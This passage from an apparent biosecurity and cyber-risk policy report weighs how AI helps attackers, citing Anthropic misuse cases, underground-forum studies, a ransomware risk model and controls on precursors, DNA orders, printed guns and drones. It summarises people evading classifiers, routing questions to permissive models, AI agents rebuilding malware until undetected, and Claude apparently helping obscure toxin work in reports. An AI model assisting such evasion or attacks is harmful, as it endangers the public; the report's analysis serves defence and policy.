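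These judgements are hard for outsiders to check. MCNAIR notes that the evidence on CB-2 depends heavily on tests that people have to run and interpret, and that the newest automated test it knew of dated from May 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists a change to the company's definition of its threshold for novel weapons, so judgements from before and after the change may not be comparable.

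### Five cases of possible misuse

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. It withheld the names of institutions and countries and said it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm.

In one case, Anthropic's classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous requests, blocked help with a grant application. Under the proposal, a military institute would make a virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. It banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and later changed the service to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

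Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The classifier restricted this person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that most of the help was clerical. In a third case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application in about an hour, on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

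The remaining two researchers worked on toxins, mostly for medical purposes. One, who worked on a national programme, told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports. The classifier rarely intervened, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new molecules.

In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist. She summarises the cases as five chats that the company blocked, which overstates what the filter did. Claude gave substantial help in at least three of them, and Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but only later.

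Unlike the lone novice, these people already had training and, in most cases, an institution behind them, and AI mainly saved them time. If 30 per cent of experts' attempts would succeed anyway, as in the invented example, AI can raise their success rate little more than threefold. It could still do great damage by helping an expert make something more harmful, which is the danger CB-2 describes. The cases also suggest that a filter designed for novices will miss much of what experts do, and that checking who the user is may work better with them.

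An assessor shouldn't count the five cases as attempted attacks, because Anthropic could not establish intent from the conversations. Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. The company points to Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed that their research was basic or defensive. The cases do show that people with relevant skills want to use these models enough to evade restrictions on them.

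Like the conventional-weapons cases, these cases are weak evidence about whether novices are also trying, because Anthropic selected notable ones. Anthropic has also been looking for state actors. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial countries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That kind of search would not find someone with a private grudge in a country where Claude is freely available.

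### Is the laboratory still the bottleneck?

Sceptics argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle and that practical work still stops almost everyone. The trial gives them good evidence. Of 153 people with a laboratory, materials and clear objectives, 144 failed to complete the core tasks, and AI made no detectable difference. A real attacker would also have to obtain everything, join the steps together and avoid attention. Aum Shinrikyo had money and graduates and still failed to do all this. YouTube's popularity among participants also supports the sceptics, because it suggests that people learn laboratory skills by watching someone else, which a written answer can't replace.

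But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which surprised the researchers. They had expected this to be difficult without a mentor, because it depends on tacit knowledge such as recognising healthy cells by eye. Some skills that experts regard as tacit may simply be ones that most novices have never had a reason to practise. The full 39 sessions came to only 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and an attacker could take much longer.

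AI guidance may also improve where it was weak in 2025. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors with genetic sequences, and interfaces that could show a user what to do instead of describing it. Even with better guidance, users would still have to do the physical work themselves.

Automation and outsourcing could remove even that requirement for some steps, because a machine or a commercial laboratory would supply the skill. This is probably the strongest reply to the sceptics, since it doesn't depend on novices learning anything. But automation and outsourcing require money and suppliers, and suppliers can ask questions, as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA already do. An attacker who outsources a step gives up some of the secrecy of working alone.

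The two sides could agree on what to monitor. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 and add warning levels between them, based on which bottlenecks have become easier to pass. In the 2025 trial, a warning level based on completing the core tasks would have shown no change, while one based on intermediate steps would have shown a small improvement.

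## Measuring how much AI helps cyberattackers

Cyberattackers don't need a laboratory, so they avoid most of the physical work that novices failed at in the biology trial. When an expert publishes an attack program, thousands of people can run exact copies of it without understanding how it works, whereas a virologist can't share lab skills this way. Software is therefore the clearest case of a tool that lets people use skills they don't have, and attackers used it that way long before they had AI.

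### Mirai and WannaCry

In 2016 three Americans aged about 20 wrote Mirai, a program that took over poorly secured cameras, routers and other household devices. It joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that one person can order to flood a website with traffic until it fails. At its peak the botnet had about 600,000 devices. The group's leader, Paras Jha, was a university student who wanted to knock rival Minecraft servers offline and sell protection against such attacks.

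Jha published the code at the end of September 2016, and other people were using it within weeks. On 21 October one group used a version of it in an attack that disabled Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites were unreachable for much of the day in parts of the United States and Europe. One of the attackers, who was under 18 at the time, later admitted that the group had been aiming at Sony's PlayStation network.

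WannaCry, which spread in May 2017, was probably the work of a state. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. It locked a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread to other machines by itself, using attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and an unidentified group had leaked. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British researcher found a way to switch it off. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that Britain's National Health Service had 50 hospitals affected, almost 20,000 appointments cancelled and £92 million in revenue lost over four days. However, most of the £92 million in the government's estimate was the cost of restoring computer systems afterwards, not lost revenue. The attackers collected only about $140,000.

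The people who attacked Dyn relied on Jha's code, and WannaCry's makers relied on the NSA's. But programs like these do only what their authors planned. WannaCry exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and the fix protected every computer that had it installed. An AI agent, by contrast, can examine an unfamiliar system, try one approach, and switch to another if it fails, which used to require a skilled person.

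### One person, 42 targets

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes attackers who used Claude in this way between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) working alone. In spring 2026, the hacktivist targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in common website software, and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The stolen data went into a search engine on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement. The attacks ran for a month, using AI access stolen from Anthropic's customers.

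Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, worked even faster. In one case they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

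A Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic links to the state espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Defenders could previously slow such a group for a while by learning to recognise its tools.

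Anthropic concludes that campaigns like these would have required many skilled people even a year earlier. This is an informed judgement, but nobody knows what the same attackers would have managed without AI. Not all of them were beginners, either. The hacktivist built a specialised scanning tool, and two members of a Chinese-speaking group that attacked about 50 organisations were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The cases are better evidence that AI can do the work of accomplices than that it can turn a novice into an expert.

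People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In some of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so the degree of automation is a poor measure of harm.

Like the weapons and biology cases, these are notable examples drawn only from Anthropic's own users, so they leave out anyone running an open-weight model on a private computer. None of the cyber cases involved Claude Mythos, whose release Anthropic restricts, so the attackers were using less capable models.

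### What criminals tell one another

Criminals' own conversations give a different picture. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and read more than 3,000 closely.

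They found a lot of excitement but little disruption. Beginners mostly preferred ready-made attack programs, which were already cheap or free and could be used without understanding how they worked. People who could already program used chatbots to save time on ordinary coding, often for their legitimate jobs. The clearest changes were in businesses that depended on volume and were already heavily automated, such as fake social media accounts, manipulation of search results and some romance scams.

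Forum users also had high hopes for "dark AI", chatbots sold as having no safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these helped beginners build working tools. People claiming to have developed one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results elsewhere. By late 2024, users were complaining that ways around mainstream models' safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues, who are critical of much AI industry rhetoric, took this as compelling evidence that safeguards were making large-scale misuse harder for novices.

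*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, offers similar evidence. Fraudsters talked about AI mainly while acquiring skills and tools. At the stages where they carried out a fraud and took the money, the study counted only eight AI-related events out of more than 1,000. It concludes that the evidence only partly supports the common view that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime.

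Forums are also an incomplete source of evidence. State hackers and serious organised criminals have little reason to discuss their methods there, and a criminal who finds a profitable use for AI may keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers would gain customers and status by demonstrating real improvements, so more evidence of success should have appeared. That is a good argument about tools for sale, but it is weaker for someone like the hacktivist, who had nothing to sell.

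Timing probably explains some of the disagreement. In discussions up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new software flaw. Anthropic reports that in 2026 the Chinese-speaking group's automated search produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to July 2026 and found that mentions of Claude had risen rapidly early that year.

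Both accounts could also be right if a few capable people improve their methods and then sell the results. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, expects this "capability packaging" to matter more than any general rise in criminals' skill. Koch cites OpenAI's finding that malicious users mostly use AI to speed up familiar methods, and a British government assessment that only highly capable groups are likely to get the full benefit of the most advanced AI in the near term. Less skilled criminals could still rent a service that others have built with it, as the people who attacked Dyn used Jha's code.

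### Inside a model of ransomware

The risk model by Murray and colleagues helps locate the disagreement because it estimates the number of attackers separately from what each of them does. Its nine scenarios range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to a state that steals missile designs. In each scenario, the attacker must complete every step in a sequence. Experts estimate how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has, first without AI and then with AI systems that can solve increasingly difficult hacking problems. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the yearly loss in dollars.

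The human experts assessed a scenario in which a gang of about ten people uses ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against firms with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues start from about 700 criminal outfits that rent ransomware from its makers. They estimate that 200 of these are gangs of the right size and that 80 of the 200 attack firms of this kind. They estimate that about ten of those 80 both steal and lock data and get in through a flaw in a public-facing system, with a plausible range of one to 40.

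Their estimate of how many attacks a gang attempts each year is no more certain. They got about 150 from the time a gang has available, 350 by working backwards from known successes, and 400 from how often a gang must succeed to keep its members motivated. They settled on 200.

For each of the nine uncertain steps of the break-in, the most likely chance of success is between 50 and 90 per cent. Multiplying these chances gives each attempt about a 6.4 per cent chance of success, so ten gangs making 200 attempts each a year would complete about 128 break-ins. If 30 per cent of victims paid $100,000 each, the gangs would take nearly $4 million. This simplified calculation uses a single value for each quantity and leaves out the victims' recovery costs, which the full model includes.

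Small improvements compound in a chain like this. If AI made every step one tenth more likely to succeed, the chance of completing all nine would rise about 2.4-fold, to 15 per cent. An assessor who tested the steps separately might dismiss each improvement as minor.

The model's estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI systems of October 2025. They rose most for amateur phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages. Estimated losses rose much further with an AI that could solve every problem on the two tests used, and such an AI is probably the better guide to attackers' capabilities by late 2026. In these estimates, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

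For eight of the nine scenarios, however, the "experts" were five characters played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the scenario that people also assessed, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities but estimated quantities such as the number of attackers at up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk was much larger, in places more than ten times as large. Oddly, the simulated experts' estimates also implied that AI reduced the risk from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the worst losses.

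Two other assumptions raise the estimates. One is that safeguards never stop attackers from using the AI's full abilities, and the other is that there are no new defences.

### Would AI bring in new attackers?

The human experts disagreed about this when they met to discuss the ransomware scenario. Some argued that technical skill was not the main barrier. A new gang needs two things that AI does not provide. One is acceptance by a ransomware supplier, and LockBit, once a leading supplier, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. The other is a reputation, because victims pay only if they take the threat seriously.

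Others expected newcomers to adapt old ransomware whose code is already public instead of relying on a supplier, especially in countries where the police do little about cybercrime. Another argument was that existing gangs might switch to this type of attack. That would raise the number of attackers in the scenario without adding any new criminals, so an assessor should check whether an apparent newcomer is an existing criminal who has changed methods.

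These business obstacles offer little protection against the malicious minority, because someone who wants to destroy a system doesn't need the victim's trust, a share in a ransomware scheme or a way to launder money. Evidence that such obstacles hold back ordinary criminals is much less reassuring about people who want to kill.

### How often cyberattacks kill

The victims of most cyberattacks lose money or privacy. The best evidence of deaths from cyberattacks comes from hospitals, where ransomware can cut staff off from patient records, test results and scans.

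*Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that the American hospitals attacked between 2016 and 2021 were larger than others and more likely to provide trauma and emergency care. Their patients may have been sicker to begin with, so simply comparing their death rates with those at other hospitals would be misleading. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay instead used insurance records to track what changed when an attack began. About 3 in 100 hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, normally died in hospital, compared with about 4 in 100 of those already there when an attack started. The economists estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The total must be higher, because the estimate leaves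 out patients with other insurance or none.

Neighbouring hospitals are also affected, because ambulances take patients to them instead. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, reports a study by Pham and colleagues of people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. At hospitals near one under attack, the share of these patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent. The drop is alarming, but the numbers are tiny, as 4.5 per cent is one patient in 22.

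The evidence on whether WannaCry increased deaths is mixed. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that English hospitals affected by the attack scored about 7 points higher on a standardised mortality index in 2017, with an interval from 3 to 11. But the index covered the whole year and the attack lasted only days, and hospitals with neglected computers may have had other problems that raised their death rates. Saira Ghafur and colleagues examined the week of the attack in a 2019 study and found about 6 per cent fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no difference in deaths.

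It is also hard to establish that an attack caused a particular death. In 2020 a woman died after ransomware disabled a Düsseldorf hospital and her ambulance had to take her to another city. German prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a 2024 attack on its laboratory supplier had caused a long wait for a patient's blood test, and that the wait had contributed to the patient's death.

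Attacks on infrastructure could kill more people, but the known cases have killed few if any. In December 2015, hackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers restored it within hours. In 2017, attackers tampered with the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt, although disabling such a system could allow an explosion or a release of toxic gas. In 2021, the operator of the Colonial fuel pipeline shut it down for several days after a ransomware attack on the company, causing fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States.

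A long power cut would be far more dangerous. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021, which left millions of homes without electricity, some for days. The cold caused many of those deaths, so an attacker would need both a lasting blackout and bad weather to do similar harm. Murray and colleagues assign their two power-grid scenarios to leading state-level hacking organisations because, they say, amateurs generally can't attack such targets. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates did claim to be able to control the current in electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports the claim without confirming it.

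### More attackers, more attacks or more harm

A rise in successful attacks isn't enough to identify what AI has changed. Any one of three changes to the simplified ransomware figures would double the number of break-ins.

| Effect of AI | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Break-ins a year | Break-ins avoided by stopping one gang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 200 | 128 | 13 |
| Twice as many gangs | 20 | 200 | 256 | 13 |
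| Twice as many attempts per gang | 10 | 400 | 256 | 26 |
| Twice the chance of success | 10 | 200 | 256 | 26 |
| Twice the harm per break-in | 10 | 200 | 128 | 13, each twice as harmful |

To tell these apart, an assessor needs more than a count of victims. If new gangs were forming, investigators would see unfamiliar gang names and probably more arrests of people with no history of hacking. If existing gangs were busier, investigators would trace more victims to the same people. If attacks were more likely to succeed, there would be fewer failed attempts for each break-in, though targets seldom report failures. If each attack did more harm, losses per victim would be larger or, at hospitals, patients would go longer without normal care.

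The 2026 cases mostly suggest that AI lets each attacker make more attacks. In the ransomware model, a ten-person gang makes about 20 attempts per member in a year, while the lone hacktivist had 42 targets in one campaign. The comparison is rough, because these were different kinds of attack and the hacktivist was exceptional. Still, it fits poorly with the model's finding that the number of attempts was never the main source of extra risk. The simulated experts had assumed that frequent attacks would attract the police and strain a gang's resources. The theft from 200 customers through one supplier, by contrast, shows greater harm per attack.

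Stolen AI access makes attackers harder to count, because one person using several customers' accounts can look like several people. Anthropic also warns that technical sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack. An investigator who assumes only a state could have carried out a sophisticated attack may overlook one person using AI.

If AI mainly speeds up existing criminals, deaths will rise as a side effect of extortion. Twice as many hospital attacks of the same severity would have killed 84 to 134 Medicare patients over those six years instead of 42 to 67. If AI creates new attackers, a few of them might want to kill. At the airline rate, a million people newly able to disable a hospital would make about one deliberate attempt at mass killing a year. Neprash and colleagues counted 91 ransomware attacks on American health care providers in 2021, so that one attempt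 would have to be far deadlier than a typical criminal attack to add as many deaths as doubling the criminal attacks would.

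## Restricting materials, equipment and services

Most cyberattackers need little more than a computer, but other attacks usually require something physical that somebody sells. A government that can't tell who belongs to the malicious minority can still try to control what its members have to buy. A good point for such a control passes four tests:

- the attacker cannot do without the item
- few suppliers provide it
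- suppliers can cheaply tell legitimate buyers from others
- substitutes are poor

Growth medium, the broth in which laboratories grow bacteria, passes the first test because bacteria need it, but fails the last because hobbyists routinely make their own. A rule for the companies that sell it would therefore achieve almost nothing. The example comes from *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the American think tank IFP, which worked with research partners to compare more than 200 possible control points in biology.

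Suppose a control stops 90 per cent of attackers who try to buy an item, but half of all attackers can manage without it. The control then prevents 45 per cent of attacks, and even the strictest checks could prevent at most 50 per cent.

### Explosive precursors

Precursors are chemicals that people can turn into explosives, and many have ordinary uses in gardens, swimming pools or workshops. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) has governed their sale in the European Union since February 2021.

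Under European Union rules, an ordinary buyer may freely purchase a restricted chemical at or below a set concentration. HCPN's *Precursors to explosives*, a Luxembourg government guide, explains that the buyer may not purchase, hold, use or import it above that limit. A member state may license exceptions for some of these chemicals after checking the applicant's criminal record, storage arrangements and reasons for needing the product. Licences cannot cover concentrations above a second, higher limit. The European Union reasons that the public has almost no legitimate use for stronger products, because weaker ones or alternatives do the same job.

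Sellers must tell the next business in the supply chain that a product is restricted. When a business wants to buy one, the seller asks for proof of identity, the customer's trade and the intended use, and keeps the answers for 18 months. Sellers must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours, even if they refused the sale. The reporting duty also covers a second list of chemicals that anyone may buy, and it applies to online marketplaces.

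For household buyers, the rules do well on the third test because almost nobody needs the strong version at home. Business buyers are harder to screen. Anders Breivik, who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011 and then 69 more in a shooting, had registered a farming company, which made his fertiliser purchases look normal. The fourth test is also a problem because attackers can choose among several kinds of explosive.

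The evidence that such rules stop plots is weak. In 2015 staff at a shop near Frankfurt reported a couple who had bought an unusually large amount of a precursor under a false name, and police found a pipe bomb at their home. A court convicted the man of weapons offences but was not convinced that he had planned an attack. A 2011 case in the United States is clearer. A chemical supplier told the FBI about an order from a student in Texas, and agents found that he had been researching targets. He is now serving a life sentence. Both cases suggest that alert sellers may matter more than the ban.

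The European Commission writes that the regulation "prevents terrorists or criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". It also lists attacks with homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019, all of which happened under an earlier, weaker version of the rules. Nobody knows how many more attacks there would have been without those earlier rules. The law gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to evaluate the new version, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019).

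The United States let one of its controls on dangerous chemicals lapse. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required sites that held such chemicals to guard against theft and sabotage. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) recounts that the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate. The legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. Senator Rand Paul had objected to the burden on businesses, and other members thought the programme overlapped with existing rules.

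When the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expired, about 3,300 high-risk sites no longer had to comply with them, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. CISA, which ran the programme, could no longer inspect sites, make them report their chemicals or hold them to their security plans, as its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* explains. Checks of workers against terrorist watchlists also lapsed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023).

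An assessor can learn little from the lapse about whether the programme prevented attacks. If the programme had kept attacks with stolen chemicals down to one every 30 years, and its end tripled the rate, there would still be a 74 per cent chance of no attack in the first three years. Security at the sites provides better evidence. The Department of Homeland Security found that sites increased their security measures by almost 60 per cent under the programme, though that figure measures effort rather than attacks prevented.

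### How a company checks a DNA order

Laboratories order synthetic DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. The IFP paper argues that synthetic DNA is the best control point in biology because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. By the paper's count, roughly 200 companies worldwide make gene-length pieces, with a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU. These pieces are hard to make at home. The company can also read the sequence, which reveals more about the customer's purpose than an order for pipettes would. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but the reasoning holds up fairly well against the four tests.

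Controls on DNA orders are least effective when someone has a substitute. A person who already has a live pathogen can modify it without ordering a whole genome, and the IFP paper ranks collections of live pathogens as a comparably important place for controls.

*Screening State of Play*, a study based on 18 interviews with DNA providers and others in the field, describes how companies usually screen orders. A company first verifies who the customer is and whether they belong to an organisation with a legitimate use for DNA. Software compares the order with known "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the closest match is one of these, a staff member reviews the order and asks the customer about export licences, the purpose of the work and safety arrangements. The company then ships the order or cancels it.

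Free software has made the sequence check cheap. Checking customers costs more, because someone has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. In a study cited by IFP, this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. If one customer in a million were an attacker, the AI-assisted checks would cost about $1.2 million per attacker, which is very little compared with the cost of a pandemic.

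### Checking an order without revealing it

Companies often don't want an outside screener to see their customers' unpublished designs, and the screener may not want to hand out a list of the most dangerous sequences. SecureDNA, a free screening system, uses cryptography to address both problems. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes how it works.

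The company's own computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces. SecureDNA uses a secret key, split among several servers, to turn each piece into a hash, a code that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. It then compares the hashes with a list of hashes of dangerous pieces. If hashing needed no key, anyone who obtained the list could hash the many public pathogen genomes and see which parts matched.

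In simplified form, the computer turns a piece into a number x, picks a random number r and sends the servers x^r. They raise this to their secret power k and return x^(rk). The computer undoes r, which leaves x^k. The database holds y^k for every dangerous piece y, and x^k matches y^k only if x and y are the same. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work backwards.

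For example, with a small prime of 23, an x of 4 and an r of 3, the computer sends 18, the remainder when 4^3 is divided by 23. With a secret k of 5, the servers return 3, the remainder when 18^5 is divided by 23. Undoing r gives 12, the remainder when 4^5 is divided by 23. The servers have seen only the 18, and without knowing r, they can't tell which piece it came from.

The company receives a decision to accept, review or refuse the order, along with a signed and dated record of the check. The screener cannot see the order, but the company can, because it must know the sequence to make the product. A match does not show whether the customer is a vaccine researcher, so somebody still has to check the customer.

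### Who screens, and how well

Estimates of how much of the nucleic acid synthesis industry screens range from under 10 to about 80 per cent, mostly because some count companies and others count market share. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Many of the 700 are small firms, and some providers outside the 69 may screen without advertising it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, estimated in 2017 that its members held 80 per cent of the commercial market, a figure cited in the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The share of companies is more relevant to security than the share of sales, because an attacker needs only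 one willing supplier, however small.

Companies that do screen have also failed tests. Zakaria and colleagues describe one in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. Specialists disagreed sharply about the method, but the IFP authors, who helped with one unpublished test and reviewed two more, say those three tests support the general finding.

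Screening against lists of known dangers leaves another gap. The consortium's screening did not flag the DNA orders behind the 2017 horsepox synthesis, because horsepox was not a regulated pathogen. AI tools that redesign proteins could make list-based checks even less reliable. In a study in *Science*, redesigned sequences got past the screening software of the time. Developers have since updated the software, and in a small laboratory test, harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep working. The IFP paper treats this as a later problem, because an attacker can already order from one of the many companies that don't screen.

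### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that replaced a 2024 framework under which suppliers vouched for their own compliance. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who buys elsewhere can lose funding and may be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

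The policy's main weakness is that it binds only federally funded buyers, who are the least likely to be attackers. It does not restrict someone with a private grudge and no federal grant. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, so suppliers may well decide to screen everybody, but NTI points out that nothing obliges them to. The policy may have more influence abroad than its wording suggests. One German provider told IFP that it adopted better screening software because customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

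*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of *Science* magazine's coverage, gives three American specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the move, but worried about pieces of DNA shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that researchers have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

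Two bipartisan bills in Congress would go further. The Senate version, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the rules would cover everyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or the equipment for it, whoever the customer is. Neither bill had passed by mid-November.

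The EU's proposed Biotech Act would place a similar duty on every seller. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that companies could be fined up to 5 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue, and that the Act is likely to be adopted in 2027. The UK has had detailed guidance since October 2024, but companies do not have to follow it. China has no national requirement, though some of its largest providers belong to the industry consortium.

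### Printed guns and drones

DNA companies can check an order before they fill it, but makers of printers and drones don't know what a customer will do with the machine.

| Control point | Can the attacker do without it? | Suppliers | Can sellers spot a legitimate buyer? | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun design files | Yes, with another kind of gun | Anyone who has a copy | No | Many other designs |
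| 3D printers | Often | Many | Hardly ever | Other workshop tools, older printers |
| Ammunition | No | Licensed dealers in many countries | Yes, where buyers need a licence | Homemade rounds, usually unreliable |
| Ready-made drones | Often | A few large makers | Hardly ever | Drones built from hobby parts |

Governments have still tried to restrict the files. New South Wales made it a crime in 2015 to possess digital plans for a gun, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Canada followed in 2023 with an offence that requires intent to make or traffic guns. In the United States, federal export rules require permission to post certain printer-ready files online. Some states also have their own bans, which gun-rights groups challenge on free-speech grounds.

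Files fail all four tests. A chemical is used up, but any number of people can use the same file. If the authorities deleted 99 of every 100 copies, someone could replace them all from the remaining one in an afternoon. People can also download a file without having to show why they want it. A possession offence is still useful when police already suspect someone, because they can make an arrest before the person has built anything.

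Other laws apply to the gun and its parts. Americans may generally make a gun for their own use without a federal licence, but it must be detectable by metal detectors. In 2022 the federal firearms agency extended serial numbers and background checks to many kits of unfinished parts, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule in March 2025. EU law goes further and treats essential components such as barrels much like whole guns. Controlling these components is better than controlling the design file, because parts that must withstand the pressure of a shot are harder to make from plastic.

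In January 2026 New York's governor proposed requiring 3D printers sold in the state to include software that blocks gun parts. Such software has to recognise a part from its shape, and many gun parts look like ordinary brackets or tubes. The requirement also wouldn't cover printers that people already own. It might stop an impulsive teenager, which would be useful if making an act less convenient makes people less willing to attempt it, as the British gas figures suggest.

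Drone law mainly regulates flight. Owners in the United States must register most drones above 250 grams, and these drones must broadcast their identity and position. Federal law also forbids arming a drone without permission. The EU has similar registration rules, and drones flown under its basic permission category may not drop anything or carry dangerous goods. A cartel that bombs villages will ignore these rules, but they still help police, because a drone that broadcasts nothing stands out when most others comply.

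One Chinese company, DJI, makes most of the world's consumer drones, so controlling sales would seem more promising. For years DJI's software kept its drones from taking off near sensitive sites such as airports. In January 2025 the company replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, and no law prevented this. The US government barred new foreign-made models from its market in December 2025, mainly over concerns about spying and dependence on China, but an attacker can use an American drone just as well.

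### One standard or one authority

The gene synthesis consortium had 40 members in 10 countries in 2025 (Diggans, 2025, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*). Its members share a protocol, a database of restricted pathogens and a form for reporting suspicious orders, but each company decides whom to supply. A single licensing authority would make that decision for every company.

If each company decides whom to supply, a scientist wrongly refused by one can try another, but so can an attacker. If a single authority decides, its refusal is final for both. The authority can also compare all the applications it receives, but if it is corrupt or careless, the controls would fail everywhere at once, and an official could refuse applications to shut out a rival or a critic.

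Under the American policy, NIST decides which sequences are of concern and tests the screeners, while suppliers still deal with their own customers. Mehta and Hopkins warn that big companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones and might shape the rules to suit themselves. They hope that clear public standards and a larger choice of outside screeners will keep small firms in the market.

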